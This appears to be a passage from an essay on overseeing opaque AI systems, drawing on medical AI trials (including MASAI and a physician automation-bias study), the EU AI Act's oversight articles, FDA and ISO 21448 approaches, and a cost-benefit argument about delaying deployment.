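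One trial suggests that warnings about unreliable AI advice help doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors consulted advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. But the researchers wrote the errors, so the three rating models were not particularly likely to make the same ones. Real errors that all four models tend to make would often get a green light.

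People can keep a human check independent of an AI system by hiding the system's output from the checker. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the program's result. If the program's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This method did better than conventional reading, and the program could not bias the radiologists' first judgement. However, it lost the main reduction in work achieved in MASAI, where most scans needed only one reader.

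### What the rules ask of overseers

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on oversight and deployment. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. Recital 72 gives the "opacity and complexity" of some systems as a reason for requiring transparency.

*Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it, along with results for particular groups of people when appropriate. This rule depends on someone being able to anticipate the failures. A provider could follow it carefully and still omit a context that nobody has thought of, because such a context is neither known nor obviously foreseeable.

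The Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, says the people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. They must therefore recognise a failure when it happens, even if they couldn't predict it. That is reasonable to expect when a car freezes at a junction, but much less so when a system gives a single scan a plausible but wrong risk score. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either, since the trained doctors in Pakistan were still misled. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on providers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which it is used cause the bias.

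The Commission's *Article 15* depends less on foresight. It requires systems to be accurate, as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and, where appropriate, protected against adversarial inputs. It also suggests backup or fail-safe plans, which can work whatever the cause of a failure, although something still has to trigger them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

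None of the three articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, set new dates, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

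In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has concentrated on how medical AI changes after approval. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to a device, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This makes repairs faster, but the manufacturer has to anticipate the changes and their risks.

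ISO 21448, a standard for automated cars published in 2022, is based on the assumption that developers may not have foreseen every hazard. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a sensor works as designed but can't cope with a situation. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must reduce the known hazards and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard's weak point is the evidence that few unknown hazards remain, which comes largely from test driving and simulation. These can easily miss rare situations.

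In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel distinguishes a military system's *predictability*, how well people can anticipate what it will do, from its *understandability*, how well they can grasp why. Civilian rules tend to treat the two as one. A commander might safely use a system she doesn't understand if it behaves predictably. But even a system that responds predictably to each object can have unpredictable effects if it chooses its own route and nobody knows what it will meet. An enemy will also look for situations where the system fails, as the adversaries trained against KataGo did, so a good record in exercises is weaker evidence than a good record in a hospital would be.

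### When withholding a system costs more

All these precautions can delay a system that would have saved lives. In the MASAI trial, according to Sánchez, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI program and 5.0 without it, and the program cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. If a screening programme sees a million women a year, a year's delay would mean finding about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening. Some of those cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths.

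The extra detections also don't seem to have come with more missed cancers. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that the program raised the rate by more than 18%, which is within the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance. These results are a reason against keeping the program out of clinics until someone can explain how it works. However, a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports using the program alongside radiologists, not replacing them with it.

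Whether to replace people with an opaque system can depend on how often failure contexts arise. Suppose the system errs on 2% of ordinary cases and 60% of cases in some failure context, while the people it would replace err on 3% of both. The system makes fewer errors overall as long as the failure context covers less than about 1.7% of cases. If an error in that context does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the system does less harm overall only if the context covers less than about 0.18% of cases.

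Nobody can work out this limit in advance for a context that nobody has identified. But the results of a randomised trial in real conditions include the harm from every context that comes up, whether or not anyone has identified it. The case for an opaque system is therefore strong when a large trial has measured the outcomes that matter, the system will work in similar conditions, and no readable model does as well. The case is stronger if each error affects one person and people can switch the system off.

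The same reasoning gives much less support to a system that could kill many people in a single failure. Each group in MASAI had about 53,000 women. Even if a group that size had no failures of a given kind, that would only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 18,000.
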